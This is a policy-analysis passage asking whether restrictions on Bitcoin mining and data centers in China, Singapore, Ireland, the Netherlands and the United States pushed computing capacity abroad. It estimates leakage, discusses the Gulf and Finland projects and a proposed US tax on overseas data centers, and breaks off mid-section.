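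The ban helped with these targets. Electricity use fell by about 5% in the average mining province, but not in Sichuan. George and colleagues suggest that some miners there kept mining in secret, using power from small dams off the main grid, and that the provincial government was slow to enforce the ban.

The ban also freed electricity for other users, and the mining provinces sent 14% more power to the rest of the country, partly because of the new dams. But the freed electricity was only 0.59% of national consumption, too little to prevent a shortage, and power cuts were widespread by September 2021 (Carbon Brief, 2021).

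Financial control is the hardest aim to assess. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* blames trading and speculation for fraud, illegal fundraising and money laundering. Mining lets people obtain coins without buying them on an exchange, so banning it should have closed one way around the trading rules, but it did so only partly. An unnamed industry insider quoted in Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (November 2021) said that at least 80% to 90% of the country's mining capacity had shut down or gone abroad. Cambridge's figures for January 2022 suggest a fall of only about half, which would have left miners in China with a fifth of world hashrate, earning around 190 bitcoin a day.

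### Similarities and differences with AI development

Like mining, AI development uses many chips and a lot of electricity, and its computers can be far from its customers. But it has no fixed reward that software divides among the remaining developers. If one developer stops training models, the others may gain customers, but their income doesn't rise automatically. George and colleagues expect AI data centers to be harder to relocate than mines because they also need advanced cooling and fiber-optic connections. Developing a model also takes skilled researchers. Computing jobs, however, can move more easily than mining machines because nothing has to be shipped. AI chips also have more uses than Bitcoin machines, which do little except mine. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped relying on mining in September 2022, GPU owners switched to other coins and almost immediately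 offset roughly 30% of the reduction. A restriction on one use of AI chips could likewise shift them to another use in the same country.

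## Where did data centers go when Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam stopped approving them?

When electricity or land ran short, Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam stopped or rationed approvals for new data centers but let existing ones keep running. This was milder than China's ban on Bitcoin mining, which made it illegal to run machines that were already installed. Capacity in all three cities kept growing for years because projects approved earlier still opened, so only the growth after that could move elsewhere. Much of Singapore's went to the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, although Johor had other attractions too. For Dublin and Amsterdam, the evidence that growth slowed is clearer than the evidence of where the missing projects went.

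### Singapore's pause and its capped reopening

In 2019, Singapore told the industry that it would stop releasing state land for data centers and stop their development on existing state land. Over the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centers with a combined capacity of 768 megawatts (MW), measured by the power their computers can draw, compared with 307 MW in the five years before that, according to the trade ministry's answer to a question in Parliament (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, 2021). The ministry said that data centers need a great deal of water and electricity, and that it wanted to slow their growth while it reviewed how to make that growth sustainable. *Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore* (Chow, Lai and Liu, 2023) puts data centers' share of the national energy supply at about 7%.

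The pause stopped new development but spared projects the government had already approved, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. Capacity therefore still rose, from more than 1,000 MW in 2021 to more than 1,400 MW in February 2026, the figure the digital development ministry gave Parliament (MDDI, 2026). Customers noticed the pause mainly through prices. Chow and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the industry, who complained that it had made scarce space even scarcer and raised costs.

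Singapore reopened applications in July 2022 with a small initial pool of 60 MW, for sites of 10 to 30 MW each (Data Center Dynamics, *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers*). The government received more than 20 proposals and awarded about 80 MW to four of them (Economic Development Board, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*, 2023). A 2024 plan promised at least 300 MW more. The research firm BMI doubted this would attract large foreign investments when neighboring markets were already building 2,500 MW (Data Center Dynamics, *Singapore lays the groundwork for smart data center growth*).

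A second call for proposals again drew more than 20 submissions. In August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, which must all build on Jurong Island. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) adds that the government will consider whether to hold another call in 18 to 24 months.

EdgeProp, a Malaysian property news site, describes the new regime as a quota of 60 MW a year. The two rounds of awards total 280 MW over the four years after the reopening, or about 70 MW a year. Approvals averaged 154 MW a year in the five years before the ministry's 2021 answer, even though the pause covered part of that time.

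Jabez Tan of Structure Research told DCD that the selection rules' emphasis on connectivity suited companies that rent space to many customers and link their networks together. It made selection harder for operators that build hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies use. A hyperscale site can need 100 MW or more, so one could have used up the pilot's whole capacity.

### Johor and Batam before, during and after the pause

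Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020. The property firm JLL puts its 2021 capacity at 10 MW, according to W.Media's *Johor & Kuala Lumpur to emerge as Southeast Asia’s biggest data center*. By 2024 it had 397 MW, about 80% of Malaysia's total, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies. In the first half of 2026 Johor had 1,110 MW in operation and another 602 MW under construction, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*. Its data center industry was by then approaching the size of Singapore's.

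Larger numbers for Johor usually include projects that nobody has started building. *Data Centres in Johor* (2024), by the industry tracker DC Byte, reported that total supply had grown 100-fold in five years to nearly 1,600 MW, but most of that was still in development. Counts of the pipeline vary widely. Cushman & Wakefield's figures for 2026 imply about 3,100 MW, whereas TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) gives Knight Frank's figure of 8,542 MW.

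Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometers south of Singapore, developed later, and the figures for it are mostly for planned capacity. The Chinese operator GDS announced a 28 MW project there in November 2021. Singapore-based Princeton Digital Group (2023) followed with plans for 96 MW. The island's first hyperscale deal came in 2024, according to DC Byte's *The Strategic Transformation of the SIJORI Data Centre Ecosystem* (2025). In 2026 DayOne, the former international arm of GDS, secured about 450 MW of grid capacity for a new campus. Converge Digest's *Singapore's DayOne accelerates growth with US$4.5 billion raise* describes the campus as part of a strategy to link Singapore, Johor and Batam.

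The companies gave several reasons for these choices. Princeton Digital Group presented its campuses in Batam and Johor as a way for customers to expand from Singapore. When GDS announced its Johor project, it cited the limited supply of new capacity in the area, according to the industry directory Baxtel, but it expected to sell the space mainly to Chinese customers expanding abroad. Its chief executive, William Huang, told investors on an earnings call that the requirements of customers in China drove the regional strategy (GDS Holdings, 2021). The company had just agreed to support a major Chinese cloud provider's expansion abroad. A shortage in Singapore made Johor easier to sell, but these customers were expanding from China rather than leaving Singapore.

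Singapore's government encouraged some of this growth next door. GDS Holdings said its location in Batam had strong support from the Indonesian and Singaporean governments, and an official of Singapore's Economic Development Board praised Princeton's project in the company's announcement. The board also listed links with offshore data centers among the strengths of the proposals it chose in 2023. A city that wants the business but lacks the land may be content to have the servers built across the border, as long as the headquarters, engineers and network connections stay.

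### How much of Johor's boom did the pause cause?

Most accounts agree that the pause mattered but differ on how much. In Fulcrum's *Data Centres*, the Malaysia specialist Francis Hutchinson calls it the catalyst for the boom. AMRO lists it as one of several factors that helped, along with cheap electricity, plentiful water, low earthquake risk and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai 2026), which covers 2017 to 2026, emphasizes AI-driven events abroad and the Malaysian government's improvised responses.

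The timing of the boom fits more than one explanation. EdgeProp dates it from the end of 2022, a few months after Singapore had reopened to new data centers. Nikkei's *Malaysia's data center boom* points out that demand for generative AI surged at the same time. But data centers take years to plan and build, so capacity that opened after 2022 could still be a response to the pause. GDS, for example, was buying land in Johor during the pause and expected to finish its first 18 MW only in early 2024.

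Comparing Johor with the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, is more informative because both have the same national government. The Klang Valley has had data centers since the 1990s, and if cheap Malaysian power and national tax breaks were enough to explain the boom, it should have had a large part of it. In 2024 it had 107 MW, about a quarter of what Johor had, and its planned additions were less than half of Johor's. Johor's distinctive advantage is that it borders Singapore, which has submarine cables and skilled workers. But almost nobody was building in Johor before 2019, when it had the same advantage, so something made the border more valuable after that. The pause is an obvious candidate, but Chinese and American cloud companies arriving in the region for other reasons would also have wanted to be near Singapore's cables.

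Johor's boom also seems too large for Singapore's restrictions alone to explain, though this estimate is rough. If Singapore had kept approving 154 MW a year for the seven years from 2019 to 2026, it would have approved about 1,080 MW. It awarded 280 MW, about 800 MW less. Johor has 1,712 MW operating or under construction, so even if the whole shortfall had been built there, a little over half of its capacity would need some other explanation.

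But that conclusion depends on the baseline. Singapore's approvals had grown two and a half times from one five-year period to the next. If they had done so again, it would have approved 1,920 MW by early 2026. It awarded 280 MW, which leaves a shortfall of about 1,640 MW, nearly as much as everything Johor has built or is building. It's doubtful that Singapore could have accommodated so much growth, since 1,920 MW would have more than doubled its capacity. The head of Equinix's Malaysian business told EdgeProp that Singapore had no physical room left to expand. If that is right, some projects would have gone to Johor for lack of land and power even without the pause, and their move can't be attributed to it.

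The newest campuses are the hardest to attribute to Singapore's pause. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) tracks one Johor site by satellite. Workers began clearing the land in June 2023. By October 2026 the site had 473 MW of computing power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the equivalent of 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is more than 1.5 times the capacity, in megawatts, that Singapore has awarded since the pause began. Epoch AI has not identified who owns the chips.

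If much of that capacity trains models, it had little need to be near Singapore's users. Fortune (2025) explains that training runs for days or weeks without exchanging messages with users, so a company can do it thousands of miles away, wherever power and land are cheap. Johor therefore competes for that work with sites worldwide. A campus that would otherwise have been built in Thailand or Texas adds to Johor's total but was not displaced from Singapore.

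Chinese demand complicates the count further. At the start of 2024, Bridge Data Centres and GDS together had 92% of Johor's live capacity, according to DC Byte. Fulcrum classes both as Chinese operators and associates Bridge with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chai argues that counts of the big cloud companies' own sites understate the Chinese presence, because many Chinese customers install their servers in rented space. If that space is included, Chinese use of Malaysian data centers may match or exceed American use. Some of these customers might have chosen Singapore if it had had room, but others wanted capacity outside China because of US chip controls and would have looked for it anyway.

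The pause probably determined where in the region the first wave of building went, and helped give Johor the power lines, contractors and reputation that attracted the next wave. The later growth owes more to AI and Chinese customers. Singapore's limits still push some projects across the border. Fitch Ratings, in BusinessToday, expects much of the demand that Singapore turned away in August 2026 to shift to Johor.

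### Johor's own limits

Johor soon ran into the problems that had led Singapore to pause. By December 2024, data centers had applied for more than 11,000 MW of electricity, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Johor rejected around 30% of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. AMRO, which reports these figures, also expects a tariff change in July 2025 to raise data centers' electricity bills by 10% to 14%.

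Water became the tighter constraint. Johor officials told investors that they could not supply water for cooling before 2027, when new pipes from wetter parts of the state should be ready, according to AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*. Data centers cooled without water could still go ahead. In November 2025 the state also said it would stop approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers. The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) quotes an official saying that such sites can use up to 50 million liters a day, as much as 200 times what higher-tier sites use.

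That figure is hard to believe. EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister* (2026) reports that all of Malaysia's operating data centers together used 28.7 million liters of water a day in January 2026. The tiers also measure how well a data center withstands equipment failures, which has little to do with how it cools its servers. Because large cloud and AI customers generally want the higher tiers, the rule may stop few of the projects that put the most strain on Johor's water and power.

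Malaysia now restricts data centers too, but its national policy favors AI more openly and reserves electricity for it. EdgeProp's *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns* reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia had stopped new applications from data centers that merely wanted cheap water and electricity, while it easily approved those that brought advanced technology and AI.

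Approved capacity also overstates how much electricity the machines use. In June 2025 Malaysia's data centers drew 603 MW, about 47% of the maximum demand they had declared, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*. New sites fill up gradually, and operators ask for more than they need. Comparing the megawatts approved in Johor with those refused in Singapore therefore doesn't measure how much computing moved.

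### Dublin's grid restrictions

Ireland restricted data centers by limiting their access to the electricity grid. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to consider three things before connecting a new data center: whether the area was short of grid capacity, whether the applicant could generate or store its own power, and whether it could cut its demand on request. The grid was most strained in Dublin, where most Irish data centers are. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, said new applicants there should not expect a connection before about 2028. Companies with existing connection agreements could still expand under them.

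Irish data centers used more electricity every year after the restriction, as figures from the CSO, Ireland's Central Statistics Office, show.

| Year | Data centers' electricity use (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
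| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

Consumption nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, so the industry had not left. But the annual increase fell by about 40% in 2024 and stayed low in 2025. A restriction on new connections would produce this pattern, because sites with existing agreements take a few years to fill and few new sites follow.

The slowdown allows a rough guess at how much growth Ireland lost. If consumption had kept rising by 1,103 gigawatt-hours a year, the average for 2021 to 2023, it would have been about 880 gigawatt-hours higher in 2025, equivalent to 100 MW running around the clock. If consumption had kept growing by 20% a year, as in 2023, the gap would be nearly 170 MW. Neither baseline allows for the worldwide rise in demand for AI, which would make the loss larger, or for high Irish electricity prices, which might have slowed growth anyway.

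Because the series covers the whole country, a data center that moved from Dublin to Cork would not reduce the total. The missing 100 to 170 MW is therefore growth that Ireland did not get. Some of it may have gone to Britain, the Nordic countries, Spain or Italy. All of them were adding data centers in these years, but that alone doesn't show that Dublin's restrictions caused any of their growth. Many companies build in several European countries at once, and a new site near Madrid may serve Spanish customers who would never have used a server in Dublin.

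Dublin also remained a busy market for some time. In 2023, two years after the restriction, it appears to have added more than 82 MW. In the property firm CBRE's comparison of Europe's five main data center markets, London added the second-least that year, at 82 MW, and Amsterdam added the least. Companies with connection agreements had little reason to leave Dublin, and their agreements had become more valuable because newcomers could not get them.

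In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 approach with a rule that lets new data centers connect again if they provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. Under the earlier restriction, a newcomer to Dublin could not build within a useful time at any price. Now it can build if it pays for its own power supply, so it will compare that cost with the cost of a grid connection in another country. Some developers will pay it and keep the computing in Ireland. If they generate the power with gas, the emissions will stay in Ireland too. The CSO figures end in 2025, too early to show the rule's effect.

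### Amsterdam's pause and the Dutch limits that followed

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer halted new data centers for a year. Officials said space was scarce, and they also worried about electricity. The local grid operator thought data centers could take as much as 37% of the city's energy by 2030, according to Global Construction Review's *Amsterdam declares halt to datacentre construction*. The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, explained at the time in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* that the halt did not affect permits already in progress or other municipalities in the region.

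Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer resumed approvals in 2020 with tighter rules. New data centers could go only in certain clusters, within fixed limits on power and floor space (DCD, *Amsterdam resumes data center building after year's moratorium*). Haarlemmermeer's power limit was 550 megavolt-amperes (roughly 550 megawatts) up to 2030, according to Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations*. The province's strategy then confined large new sites to Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon, a rural municipality to the north (DLA Piper, 2022). Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer added more limits in December 2023.

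The Dutch national government began restricting the largest sites in 2022. Since January 2024 it has allowed new hyperscale data centers only in Hollands Kroon and part of Het Hogeland in the far north, according to the research firm TeleGeography. The limit applies to projects of 70 MW or more. Political opposition also ended the country's largest proposal, a 200 MW Meta data center in Zeewolde. The state owned part of the site, and lawmakers decided not to sell it.

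Amsterdam's first halt had little effect on construction in 2020. Providers still added 51 MW that year because projects that already had permits went ahead, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *Two years after the Amsterdam moratorium* (2021). The longer-term effect looks larger. The Amsterdam market had 771 MW before the halt, by the association's count in DCD's *Amsterdam pauses data center building*, and had regularly grown 10% to 15% a year, so an ordinary year would have added 77 to 116 MW. DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* reports that the market added 62 MW in 2023, the least of the five main European markets, and nothing in the first quarter of 2024. It also found slightly fewer data centers in the Netherlands in 2023 than in 2019. The shortfall is about tens of megawatts a year, a rough estimate because the 771 MW may cover a wider area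 than the later counts.

Some projects went to other parts of the Netherlands. In 2021 the Dutch Data Center Association counted plans for 211,000 square meters of new data center space, more than a third of it outside the Amsterdam region. It attributed the growing demand outside the region to the halt. Google started building a €600 million data center in the northern province of Groningen in April 2024. The national restriction is designed to steer the largest projects toward the few northern locations it leaves open, much as Singapore steered projects toward Batam.

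The industry believes other projects went abroad. According to the association's 2024 report, the halt caused a sharp drop in international demand, which moved to other locations in Europe. CBRE's *Demand for AI and data processing is growing exponentially* also says that developers and customers turned to other European markets after 2019. Andrew Jay of CBRE told DCD that Amsterdam had made itself less attractive, while Frankfurt, London, Paris and Dublin had done nothing to become either more or less attractive.

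These accounts come from people with a commercial interest. In 2021 the association wanted investors to return and described a market that had recovered and adapted. Three years later it was fighting new restrictions and stressed the lasting damage. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the national limits came in between, but neither includes an example of a project that left Amsterdam and where it went.

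Amsterdam may have lost projects as much because of its reputation as because of the rules. Edgar van Essen, who runs the local operator Switch Datacenters, told DCD that the halt covered less than 20% of Amsterdam but that foreign companies thought the entire city had closed. An American firm that saw the headline would move on to another city without checking the municipal boundaries. If van Essen is right, a local restriction can displace projects it never prohibited, and a count of refused permits would not include them.

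### Distance, purpose and the missing leakage rate

Much of Singapore's overflow stayed nearby because distance adds delay between user and server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a server 25 kilometers away in Johor or Batam adds only a quarter of a millisecond to a round trip. A company can run machines there almost as if they were in Singapore. Frankfurt and Paris are roughly 400 kilometers from Amsterdam, which adds about 4 milliseconds, enough to matter to a financial trader but not to someone watching a film. European operators could therefore spread their projects over several cities, which may be one reason no single place grew as Johor did. Dublin's restriction in 2021 removed one of the obvious alternatives to Amsterdam.

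Large AI campuses went up in Johor, which industry insiders had not foreseen. Those whom Chow and colleagues interviewed for their 2023 study had expected AI and financial trading to stay in Singapore because both needed fast connections, and streaming, social media and cryptocurrency mining to move to cheaper neighbors. They may still prove right about inference for users who need instant answers, but they treated AI as one kind of work when training has quite different needs.

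Projects that moved abroad still saved land and electricity at home, but they may not have reduced emissions. Singapore also cited its climate commitments as a reason for the pause. Its power stations burn mostly natural gas, while Malaysia still relies heavily on coal, so a data center in Johor probably emits more for the same work. If most of the refused capacity was built there instead, the pause helped Singapore meet its national target while raising the world's emissions, which is the backfire condition. Singapore now requires its newest data centers to get at least half their power from green sources, which widens the gap in emissions, though operators in Johor have also begun to buy renewable energy.

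None of the three cases provides enough evidence to estimate a leakage rate. The increase in Johor is well documented, but the share of it caused by Singapore's pause is not. Depending on which of the two baselines is used, the capacity Singapore did not approve equals between a little under half and nearly all of what Johor has built or is building. For Dublin and Amsterdam, we can guess the reduction at home to within a factor of about two, but not the increase elsewhere.

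Better records of applications would narrow these gaps. Singapore received more than 20 proposals in each of its two rounds and accepted four each time, so its government knows which companies it turned away and how much capacity they wanted. Irish grid companies and Dutch municipalities hold similar lists. Researchers could estimate how many refusals led to a data center elsewhere by comparing what refused and accepted applicants built over the next few years. The accepted companies would be the baseline, because they faced the same AI boom and the same cheap land in Johor. Researchers would still need to adjust for governments choosing the stronger proposals, and for companies that never applied because they had heard about the restrictions. They would also need data on the electricity each site used, since Malaysian data centers have drawn only about half of what they declared.

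## Is opposition to data centers in the United States sending AI capacity abroad?

There is little evidence so far that opposition to data centers in the United States is sending AI capacity abroad. American communities and states have blocked or paused many data centers, but there seems to be no documented case of a developer moving a rejected project to another country. A developer that loses one site can usually try another county or state first. The restrictions are also so recent that any move abroad would show up mainly in announcements. President Donald Trump nevertheless threatened in November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centers overseas.

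### Pauses, ballot measures and polls

In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order pausing certain permits for large data centers for up to a year. Trump attacked the order and accused Hochul of political motives (Combs, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*, 2026). By August several state and local governments had paused construction (SiliconANGLE, *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback*, 2026). Republicans have joined the opposition too, including Mike Rogers, a Trump-backed Senate candidate in Michigan, who proposed suspending projects across the state for a year (FNNews, 2026).

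Voters also favored limiting development in 52 of 53 ballot measures on data centers in 13 states through November 2026. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) cites the count from the election reference site Ballotpedia.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, but Congress has not enacted one. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may improve the proposal's chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it.

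The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who oppose data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, reaching nearly 70% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Gallup put local opposition to AI data centers at 70%. In a Pew Research Center survey cited in NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers*, more people said data centers were bad than good for the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby.

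### The case that capacity will leave

The Annenberg and Gallup figures come from *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, by Jesse Marks of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington research group. Marks makes the fullest argument that capacity will leave the United States. AI companies are planning far more computing just as Americans become less willing to live near it. Marks writes that this is pushing Silicon Valley to explore moving some of its demand abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are positioning themselves to receive it. He also cites a Brookings Institution analysis suggesting that growing constraints at home could push a meaningful share of future capacity abroad. Barnes makes a similar forecast for Latin America.

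But Marks's argument relies on crowded grids and scarce equipment as well as local opposition. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted the use of some foreign grid equipment, which could delay projects further. If a company goes abroad because it can't get a transformer in the United States, lifting county moratoriums wouldn't bring it back. Other countries have grid shortages too. The International Energy Agency's estimate that such shortages could delay about 20% of planned data centers comes from its work on energy demand for AI worldwide, and Dublin and Amsterdam had the same problem.

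Trump warns mainly about China. In August 2026 he suggested that delaying construction would benefit China, according to Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers*. In November he said that data centers could not go to other countries "because China will take all of them". It isn't clear whether he meant that China would host the data centers, control them or gain in some other way.

The August argument doesn't depend on displacement. If American companies build less and Chinese companies build what they had planned, China's share of world computing rises. Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin mining rose partly for the same reason when China's fell. A government worried about a race with China may care about a rise in China's share, but that is a separate harm from leakage. Leakage would occur only if the American restrictions caused more building in China, for example by freeing up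 chips that Chinese companies could then buy. US export controls exist partly to prevent such purchases.

### Google's investment in Finland

Trump has linked only one foreign project to American permits, Google's expansion in Finland. In September 2026 Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion there in 2027 and 2028, at Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala (Google, 2026). Five days later Trump wrote on social media that Google was going to Finland because it thought getting approval in the United States was too difficult, and he urged the company to reconsider, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026).

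Google's announcement, *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment* (Koley, 2026), instead attributes the expansion to growing demand for services such as Search, Maps and Gemini, and doesn't mention American permits. That omission proves little, since a company has little reason to criticize its home regulators while announcing a foreign investment. Google's history in Finland is better evidence that it had other reasons to expand there. It has run a data center at Hamina for 15 years and knew the country well.

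Finland also attracts companies for reasons unrelated to American voters. It has available land and power, which are scarce in most of Europe, according to OODA Loop's *Google to invest record $15 billion in AI infrastructure*. Microsoft is building data centers in southern Finland to give Finnish customers local computing and storage, a project already under way in 2022, and TikTok is spending €1 billion on its second Finnish site, according to Fortune (2026). These companies had reasons to build in Finland before the American backlash of 2026, and Google probably had the same ones.

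The timing supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026) reported in *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* that by October 2026 Google's contractors had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees at Muhos, stripped topsoil and built site roads. Google must have chosen the site well before it announced the investment, and quite possibly before New York's order in July. Earlier refusals in other states could still have influenced the choice, but nobody has identified an American site that Google gave up for it.

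Finland is not an obvious place to escape regulation either. Its licensing authority told Google's subsidiary to suspend any preparatory work with significant environmental effects at Muhos and Kajaani until it had finished the required impact assessments. More than 96,000 people have signed a petition asking the Finnish parliament for tighter control of data centers, including grid rules modeled on Ireland's and a fee to compensate local communities. A company that left the United States to avoid public opposition could soon face it in Finland too.

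### What happens to refused projects

The number of cancellations in the United States is large. The research group Data Center Watch counted 75 canceled projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Childs (2026), in *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents*. For comparison, Bragg reports that companies had almost 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in the country in December 2025. The cancellations therefore amount to about 2.5% of that pipeline in one quarter, or 10% a year if they continue at the same rate. (These are counts of projects, so a small server building weighs as much as a giant campus.)

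After a data center project is canceled, the developer may build it in another state or return to the same county a year later with a better offer. Some canceled projects would never have been built, because developers sometimes propose more sites than they need and drop the weakest. Only a project that moves to another country because of the refusal counts as displacement from the United States, and a list of cancellations doesn't identify those projects.

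Even if Google's entire investment in Finland, about $15 billion, replaced canceled American projects, it would equal only about 12% of the value canceled in that quarter. This figure is not a leakage rate, because other companies also build abroad and the canceled projects that moved to another state should not count as national losses. But anyone who argues that opposition is driving a large part of AI capacity overseas would have to identify other projects that moved abroad.

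The main difference from Singapore is that developers refused permission in the United States have alternatives at home. In Singapore they had nowhere else in the country to go, and Johor was just across the border. A developer refused in one American county can apply in thousands of others, keeping the same currency, the same federal law and often the same customers. Trump made this point, perhaps unintentionally, in August 2026, when he wrote that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor" and added that plenty of other places wanted them, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers* (2026).

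The size of some projects also makes them hard to move abroad. The Stratos project in Utah, which drew protesters to the state capitol, might use 9 gigawatts, according to Barnes. That is more than the highest estimate of Johor's entire pipeline, about 8.5 gigawatts, and about a third of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Few countries could host all of such a project, so a developer would have to split it among several countries or find another large site in the United States.

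Data center construction could still shift abroad later. According to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), opposition to municipal permits has already become a bottleneck. If enough states follow New York, the domestic alternatives will become fewer and more expensive. A national moratorium would leave companies with only foreign sites to build on. We can't estimate from local pauses how many would go abroad, because so far companies have had other options in the United States.

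A better test would follow each company's planned capacity and compare the share planned abroad before and after the refusals began. If opposition at home is sending capacity abroad, companies with many refused projects should increase their foreign share more than companies with few. The comparison needs several years of data, because a company that switched countries in the summer of 2026 would probably not open its new site before 2028.

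### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, at a White House press conference, Trump said that American companies that build data centers in other countries would face a "tremendous tax". He first said that the government would not allow such building, but then said that companies could do it if they paid. He also said the administration would not let a proposed data center in Finland proceed, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He didn't name the company, but Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, connects the remark with Google's plan.

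Trump gave no rate, starting date or list of the companies that would pay, and admitted he hadn't told officials about the idea beforehand. The legal basis is also unclear. Bragg notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask Congress or rely on existing executive powers. The White House's summary of the press conference repeated the remarks, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, according to Stan. No formal proposal appears to have followed by early December.

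Finland had already played down an earlier objection from Trump. After the September post, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said he was not very worried and did not expect Google to withdraw, according to *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (Suopanki, 2026).

The threat of a tax matters even if the tax is never imposed, because most forecasts of displacement assume that companies are free to leave. When China banned Bitcoin mining, exports of mining machines rose, and the Chinese government did not stop them. But a government that wants to keep an industry can make it more expensive to leave as well as easier to stay.

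The effect of a tax depends on a company's other options. Suppose a refused project would cost 100 in another state, including delays and payments to the community, and 105 in Finland. The company would stay in the United States with or without the tax. If Finland would cost only 95, a tax of more than 5 would keep the project in the United States. But if no state will accept the project, the company must either build abroad and pay the tax or not build at all. If the tax led some companies not to build, local opposition would reduce total computing more than it would without the tax, which is the opposite of what Trump wants.

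The tax would also be hard to target. In Bragg's article, Ina Fried, a colleague at Axios, comments that companies with data centers in the United States often need others abroad for reliability, for fast responses, and to obey laws that require them to process data in a particular country. A tax on all foreign construction would apply to Microsoft's servers for Finnish customers, even though no American county had refused them. A tax on displaced projects alone would require officials to decide what each company would have built at home, which is the baseline problem again. And unless the tax also covered rented capacity, an American company could avoid it by renting from a foreign operator, such as the one that built the large campus in Johor.

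Trump has also urged communities to bargain with developers. At the same press conference, according to Stan, he said data center builders in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to win approval for a project, and that residents elsewhere were getting $10,000 each. Technology companies have promised to take fewer public subsidies, be less secretive and give more money to places that accept data centers. If developers will pay this much for local consent, they must expect an American site to be worth considerably more than the next best alternative, at home or abroad.

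### Local aims

Supporters of a pause can reply that it was never meant to reduce the world's computing. If a county wants to protect its wells, the pause works when a data center is built in Finland or Texas instead, even if total capacity stays the same. The opponents' warning about offshoring is then about lost investment and national strategy, which a county may reasonably consider less important than its water supply. Critics can also object to moratoriums without predicting that data centers will move elsewhere. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, emphasize the need to hold companies accountable.

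The reply works less well for electricity bills. Power grids cross county and state lines, so a data center that moves 50 miles may still compete for power from the same plants and add to the cost of the same transmission lines. The county that refused it avoids the noise and water use, but its residents may still pay higher bills, without the tax revenue that the host county receives. That county would be better off if the data center moved abroad than if it moved nearby. A tax that kept refused projects in the United States could therefore raise bills for residents of the counties that refused them.

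## Are the Gulf data-center deals a case of displacement?

On present evidence, most of the data-center capacity that American companies and Gulf governments have planned since May 2025 is additional, not displaced from the United States by restrictions. The US government helped arrange the deals more than a year before New York's pause, and nobody has identified an American site that they replaced. Power shortages in the United States may lead companies to build more projects abroad later. But companies could not easily escape American rules by moving to the Gulf, because data centers there depend on chips that the US government can withhold.

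### What is planned, and what is running

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build it on 10 square miles and operate it with American companies. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. For comparison, all the data centers operating in Johor in the first half of 2026 totaled about 1.1 GW.

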